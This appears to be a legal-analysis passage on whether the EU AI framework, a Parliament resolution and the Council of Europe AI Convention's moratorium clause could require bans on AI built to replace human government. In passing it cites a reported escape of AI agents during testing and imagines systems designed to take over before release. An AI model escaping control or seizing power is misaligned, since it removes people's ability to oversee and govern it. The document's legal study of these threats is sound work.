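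### Parliament's resolution on political responsibility

In a resolution adopted on 12 November 2026, the European Parliament came closer than the AI Act does to saying that humans must govern. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reports that the resolution passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. Members said that AI should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions. They accepted that it could help with lawmaking, such as by evaluating existing legislation, but wanted its use in EU institutions to stay human-centred and under human oversight.

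A week earlier, Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, had told members that AI could help them draft amendments but that they remained personally responsible for every legislative decision, according to Kitson's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* (2026).

The statement about political responsibility was not in the first draft, *θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στο πλαίσιο της ευρωπαϊκής ολοκλήρωσης* (Κεφαλογιάννης, 2026), which the Greek member Emmanouil Kefalogiannis presented in March. He described AI governance as a constitutional matter, because AI affects the exercise of public power, and cited the treaty articles on representative democracy. Those articles are arguably a better foundation for the authorship version than dignity. Under Article 10 of the Treaty on European Union, citizens are directly represented in Parliament and have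 the right to take part in the Union's democratic life. That right would mean little if machines made the political decisions, and a court could reach that conclusion without deciding whether humankind has dignity.

The resolution also has an advantage over every rule on oversight, because it does not depend on harm. Even if everybody in Europe wanted a wise and gentle machine to replace their ministers, the handover would contradict the resolution. However, the resolution would not forbid people to let humanity die out if they governed themselves to the end, and it covers how public institutions use AI, not what companies may train.

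But Haberler's *Avrupa Parlamentosu yapay zekada insan denetimi çağrısını 405 oyla kabul etti* (2026) describes the resolution as non-binding. No court could enforce it against a government or company, though a judge might cite it as evidence of a political view. Members seem to have thought the law needed additions. They called for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and for new Charter rights, including "algorithmic transparency" and protection of a person's identity and likeness. Laulhé Shaelou and Razmetaeva had also argued for new rights, partly because they expect that keeping regulation human-centred will become harder as algorithms spread. Neither of the Charter rights The Brussels Times names is a right to be governed by human beings, and adding any right to the Charter would require all member states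 to agree.

Ordinary legislation would be easier. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a majority of all members of Parliament (361 of 720) can formally ask the Commission to propose a law, and the Commission must give reasons if it declines. The resolution received 405 votes, more than such a request needs. Kefalogiannis's draft was an ordinary own-initiative report and contained no such request.

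## The Council of Europe AI Convention and its moratorium clause

States had already negotiated an international agreement on AI when the European Parliament called for one in November 2026. The Framework Convention, a Council of Europe treaty, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its clause on moratoria and bans does not list the forbidden practices, so it could in principle cover AI that would displace humanity. Nobody can enforce the clause yet because too few parties have ratified the treaty.

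### Dignity and individual autonomy

Article 7 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy" in connection with AI. A state that thinks its existing laws do this well enough does not have to pass new ones.

The drafters explained their choices in an Explanatory Report, which the Council of Europe (2024) published alongside the treaty. The report can help readers understand the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it. According to the report, upholding dignity means respecting the inherent worth of "each individual", and AI should not dehumanise individuals, undermine their agency or reduce them to "mere data points". This is the individual reading of dignity, and the drafters did not mention any dignity of humankind.

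Their comments on autonomy help the resident more. They wrote that individuals should have "control over the use and impact of artificial intelligence technologies in their lives". People living under a machine they could never overrule would have lost that control, and each could complain about it without relying on species dignity. But in a peaceful replacement, people would be exercising their autonomy when they freely let machines do more and more of the work and freely decided not to have children. Article 7 would more naturally protect their choice than forbid it.

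The drafters also warned against anthropomorphising AI systems in a way that interferes with human dignity. A company that presented its system as humanity's rightful heir might be doing that. But this objection, like the argument from *Omega* about the attitude a company promotes, is to how the company talks about its machine, and the company could meet it by talking differently.

### The moratorium clause, word by word

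Under Article 16(4), a party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban", or for "other appropriate measures", on "certain uses" of AI "where it considers" those uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The word "shall" creates an obligation, but only to assess. A government that studies the matter carefully and concludes that it needs no ban has complied. If it concludes that it must act, the words "other appropriate measures" allow it to choose licensing, testing or supervision instead of a ban.

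The moratorium clause covers "certain uses" of AI, which makes it hard to invoke against a training run. Most of the treaty refers more broadly to "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, which include design and development. Letting a machine run a ministry is a use of AI, but training the machine is not obviously one. One could reply that banning the intended use would make the training pointless. That is true of most products, but a system built to take over might act before anyone puts it to use.

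The most important words in the clause are "where it considers". According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, each party decides for itself which uses are incompatible and whether to respond with a ban or something milder. Read literally, the clause requires a government to assess whether to ban a use only after that government has found the use incompatible.

However, a government cannot refuse to assess the risks of AI. Article 16(1) also requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing and preventing those risks, and international law requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. A party that openly accepted that a use of AI would end democracy, and then did nothing, would be in breach. But each party still judges for itself whether a use of AI triggers the moratorium clause.

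The word "or" in the clause's list of criteria helps the resident most, because a use that is incompatible with democracy meets the criteria even if it violates nobody's rights. A party could therefore consider banning a handover of government to machines without identifying a victim, which the dignity clauses have not clearly allowed.

The drafters advise that, because moratoria and bans are grave measures, a party should consider one only if it judges that a particular use poses an unacceptable risk. The party may first examine whether it can mitigate that risk. It should also set up a review procedure so that it can lift the ban once the risk has fallen enough, and it should consult the public.

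A parliament that followed this advice would pass a law with narrow aims and regular reviews, much like the law an EU court would look for under the proportionality test. The advice works well for a ban on dangerous systems but poorly for a ban on peaceful replacement, because someone who thinks humanity should never give way to machines is not objecting to a risk that engineers might one day reduce.

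### From "shall be banned" to "assess the need"

The moratorium clause was originally stronger. The chair of the drafting committee proposed the first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2022), in June 2022. The *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023) followed in January 2023. The negotiators had completed a second reading by December 2023, according to the *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023). The clause had almost its final wording by March 2024, when governments agreed to send the *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights* (2024) to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly for its opinion.

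| Version | What a state would have to do | What a ban could cover | Who decides, and how |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | Make a moratorium or ban legally possible, and ban some listed practices outright | AI systems, including their design and development | National authorities, using a common method and "on an objective basis" |
| January 2023 | Make a moratorium or ban legally possible | "Certain applications" | The competent national authority, if it thinks a ban appropriate and necessary |
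| March 2024 and final text | Assess the need for a moratorium, ban or other measure | "Certain uses" | Each party, according to what it considers incompatible |

The first version listed practices that "shall be banned", but the second did not. The list would not have helped the resident much. It covered social scoring and several uses of AI by public authorities, such as using biometrics to infer people's emotions. Its most general item, on uses incompatible with the core values of democratic societies, also applied only to public authorities, so it might have covered a government's takeover project but not a company's.

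A sentence in Article 5 of the 2022 draft was a much greater loss. It would have required states to ensure that AI research, design, development and application "are not aimed at undermining or curtailing" fundamental rights or the functioning of democracy. This rule covered private companies, applied at the research stage and depended on purpose. The company in the example announced that its system would take over from humanity, and that announcement would have been evidence against it. The sentence is missing from the January 2023 version, and the final treaty contains nothing equivalent.

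The clause became weaker, but not in every respect. Under the 2022 and 2023 drafts, a state could have enacted a power to ban AI and never considered using it. The final text requires a party to consider a ban once it has found a use of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also restored those criteria, which the January 2023 clause had left out.

Several groups pressed for changes. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of comments* (2022), one commentator asked whether anyone had analysed the administrative burden of the proposed risk assessments and mentioned innovation as a concern. The civil liberties group Statewatch published the first draft on its page *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which reports that the United States had civil society organisations excluded from the process. The Explanatory Report lists 68 civil society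 and industry representatives as observers, though observers can attend a negotiation without helping to draft the text. CADE's *Council of Europe opens AI convention for signature* reports that the text was "significantly weakened" during negotiations and that the EU's data protection supervisor called it a missed opportunity.

This history would probably count against the resident. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a court to consult a treaty's drafting history to confirm what the text means or to resolve an ambiguity. The company would argue that states removed a clear duty to ban from the draft. The resident could answer that the early drafts were working proposals that states had never agreed to, so the removal is weaker evidence than a vote against a ban would be. Even so, it is difficult to interpret a treaty as containing a duty that its drafters removed.

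### What the treaty leaves out

The Framework Convention applies in full only to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 requires parties to "address risks and impacts" but lets them choose whether to apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary ones, according to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the treaty's coverage of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it. The negotiators included non-European states such as the United States, Canada and Japan.

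Each party has to declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to private actors or take other measures. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces three declarations. Norway will apply the principles to private actors, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply them to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, and a company that is only training a system does none of these things.

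The treaty also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, but it does cover "testing or similar activities" carried out in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The resident could cite the July escape of OpenAI's agents, because a test that can end in an escape clearly has the potential to interfere with other people's rights.

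It is less clear whether training counts as an activity "similar" to testing. The resident would argue that developers constantly test a large model while they train it, and that a system designed to take over might try to do so before anyone released it. This argument is reasonable, and the exception is worded more openly than the AI Act's exception for tests in real-world conditions. But the argument would bring only the risky tests under the treaty, and the consequences would still depend on the government's own assessment.

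The treaty also excludes matters of national defence. Parties do not have to apply it to AI activities that protect their national security either, provided they respect international law and their own "democratic institutions and processes". A security agency building a machine to replace those institutions could hardly meet that condition, but an army might not have to, because the defence exclusion carries no such condition.

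The treaty also gives the resident no new rights. The drafters stated that they did not intend any provision to create new human rights or human rights obligations. The treaty is meant to ensure that states apply their existing obligations to AI. Similarly, Article 14 requires remedies for human rights violations only to the extent that a party's other international obligations already do. If no existing right covers peaceful replacement, the treaty does not create one.

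### The best case for a duty to ban

The resident's lawyer would have a stronger argument from democracy than from dignity. Article 5 of the final treaty requires parties to have measures that seek to ensure that AI systems are not used to undermine the integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions. The drafters had in mind things such as free elections, the separation of powers and effective oversight of the executive. They wrote that democracy also assumes that individuals can influence decisions made on their behalf. People who had permanently lost control to a machine could not influence those decisions.

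Article 5 protects institutions, so a claim under it does not require an injured person. The article might apply even to a handover of power that everybody voted for, since a parliament that can never take its powers back is no longer effective.

The lawyer would then point out that the drafters intended the treaty to cover "any and all activities" from an AI system's design to its retirement, no matter who carries them out. The drafters also meant it to cover future risks as well as current ones, and noted that certain risks can be dealt with effectively only at the design stage. A takeover is the clearest example, because nobody could enforce the treaty after a successful one.

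Finally, the Vienna Convention requires Article 16(4) to be read in the light of the treaty's purpose, which is to make AI activities "fully consistent" with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must consider a system's intended use and fit their measures to the severity and probability of the harm, and the drafters added that reversibility matters too. Safeguards can make most dangerous uses acceptable, but if a system is meant to end human self-government permanently, any safeguard that worked would defeat its purpose, as under the rules from the collider case. A government that assessed such a system honestly would therefore have to conclude that a ban was needed, so its duty to assess would in practice become a duty to ban.

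This argument is serious when applied to the company in the example, which has announced its aim. It is weaker for developers who want powerful systems without a takeover, because safeguards might be enough for them. It does not apply if humanity governs itself until it dies out, because democracy does not require anyone to have children.

Even the strongest version of the argument conflicts with the text. Under the Vienna Convention, interpretation begins with the ordinary meaning of the words, and a treaty's purpose helps to choose between meanings the words can bear. "Assess the need" cannot mean "ban", and "where it considers" cannot mean "where a court considers". The treaty's purpose is also mixed. The preamble praises responsible innovation as well as democracy, and the drafters wrote that they did not intend to regulate AI technologies as such. They left each party to decide how to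 balance the competing interests.

The resident also has no court in which to make the argument. Parties that disagree about the treaty must settle the matter through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The Conference of the Parties, where their representatives will meet, can recommend an interpretation, but its recommendations do not bind anyone. A more promising, indirect route is through the European Court of Human Rights, which sometimes reads the European Convention in the light of newer treaties. It could cite this one as evidence that European states see AI as a danger to rights and democracy.

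### A treaty with one ratification

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, according to a notice from the Council of Europe (2026). In October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories, and the EU was still the only one that had ratified. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

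The EU's 27 member states all belong to the Council of Europe, but they cannot supply the three ratifications needed from its members. Their governments agreed in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that the EU has exclusive power to conclude this treaty and that only the EU should become a party. As a fallback, the Commission would propose letting member states join if the EU fails to get 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, but the Conference will adopt its voting rules only after the treaty is in force. The three ratifications must therefore come from the 19 other members of the Council of Europe. Of these, 15 have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

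The treaty will change little inside the EU once it is in force. Under Article 3 of the Council's decision, the EU will implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The AI Act contains no ban on systems that would displace humanity, so the treaty will not introduce one by itself.

The duty to assess will fall on the EU as the party, not on Germany or any other member state separately. The EU could use the Commission's existing yearly review of the AI Act's banned practices to meet it. The first review concentrated on harms that had happened or were reasonably likely to happen, so a resident could fairly complain that nobody had considered a ban on takeover systems in it. The EU could answer that the treaty leaves the method of assessment to each party.

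The EU courts would probably not let the resident rely on Article 16(4) directly. Treaties that the EU has concluded bind its institutions and member states, but an individual can invoke a provision in court only if it is clear, precise and not dependent on further measures. In a 2011 case about the protection of brown bears in Slovakia, the Court of Justice held that a clause in an environmental treaty failed this test. The Court still told national courts to interpret their own procedural rules, as far as possible, in line with the treaty's aims. The moratorium clause depends even more on further decisions than the clause in the bear case did, so the resident could at most expect it to have a similar influence on how judges read other laws.

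One recital in the Council of the EU's decision would help a government defend a national ban on training. It describes the AI Act as harmonising the rules on placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, but does not mention developing them. Germany could cite the recital to support its argument that the Act leaves training before release to the member states. This is slight evidence, because the decision concerns a different instrument, but the governments that wrote the recital include those that negotiated the Act.

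### What "each party" means in practice: the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom signed the Framework Convention on the day it opened but has not ratified it. On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the House of Commons, using a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Stan reports that the bill would prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems. This is wider than the treaty's "uses" because it includes development. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

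If the treaty had already been in force for the United Kingdom, the refusal would almost certainly have complied with Article 16(4). The government could have said that it did not consider the development of superintelligence incompatible with human rights or democracy, and so had nothing further to assess, or that it had assessed the need for a ban and preferred other measures. The signatories might have thought either answer reckless, but their opinion would have had no legal weight against the government's under the treaty. They could at most have insisted on evidence that the government had examined the risks, as Article 16 requires, and on a proper public discussion under Article 19.

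The United Kingdom would also have complied with the treaty if Parliament had passed the bill. Article 22 lets any party grant wider protection than the treaty requires, so a ban on development would not conflict with the treaty merely because Article 16(4) mentions only uses. One party could therefore make it a crime to build a superintelligence while another, on the same evidence, subsidised the work.

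The United Kingdom has signed the convention but not ratified it, so for now it is only required to refrain from acts that would defeat the convention's object and purpose. Declining to support a bill is not such an act. Ratification alone would not let a British resident sue under the convention, because British courts do not enforce a treaty until Parliament has made it part of domestic law.

If the British government changed its mind and imposed a ban, the treaty would be more useful to it. A company challenging the ban could not easily portray it as an eccentric interference with science. The states that negotiated the treaty, including the home countries of several leading developers, had accepted that some uses of AI may need to be prohibited. The government would still have to explain why it had banned development as well as use.

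A national ban would still leave people exposed to systems trained abroad. The signatories of the letter also asked Burnham to use the United Kingdom's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The Framework Convention encourages parties to cooperate in preventing harm and requires them to exchange information about serious risks, including those found in research, but it does not require any party to respect or copy another's ban.

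States could change that by adding a protocol to the treaty. They foresaw in its preamble that "further instruments" might address specific issues, and the Council of Europe has already banned human cloning through a protocol to the Oviedo Convention. A protocol on AI could likewise forbid the development of systems meant to take permanent control from human beings, and could state that the prohibition covers training. It would bind only the states that ratified it.
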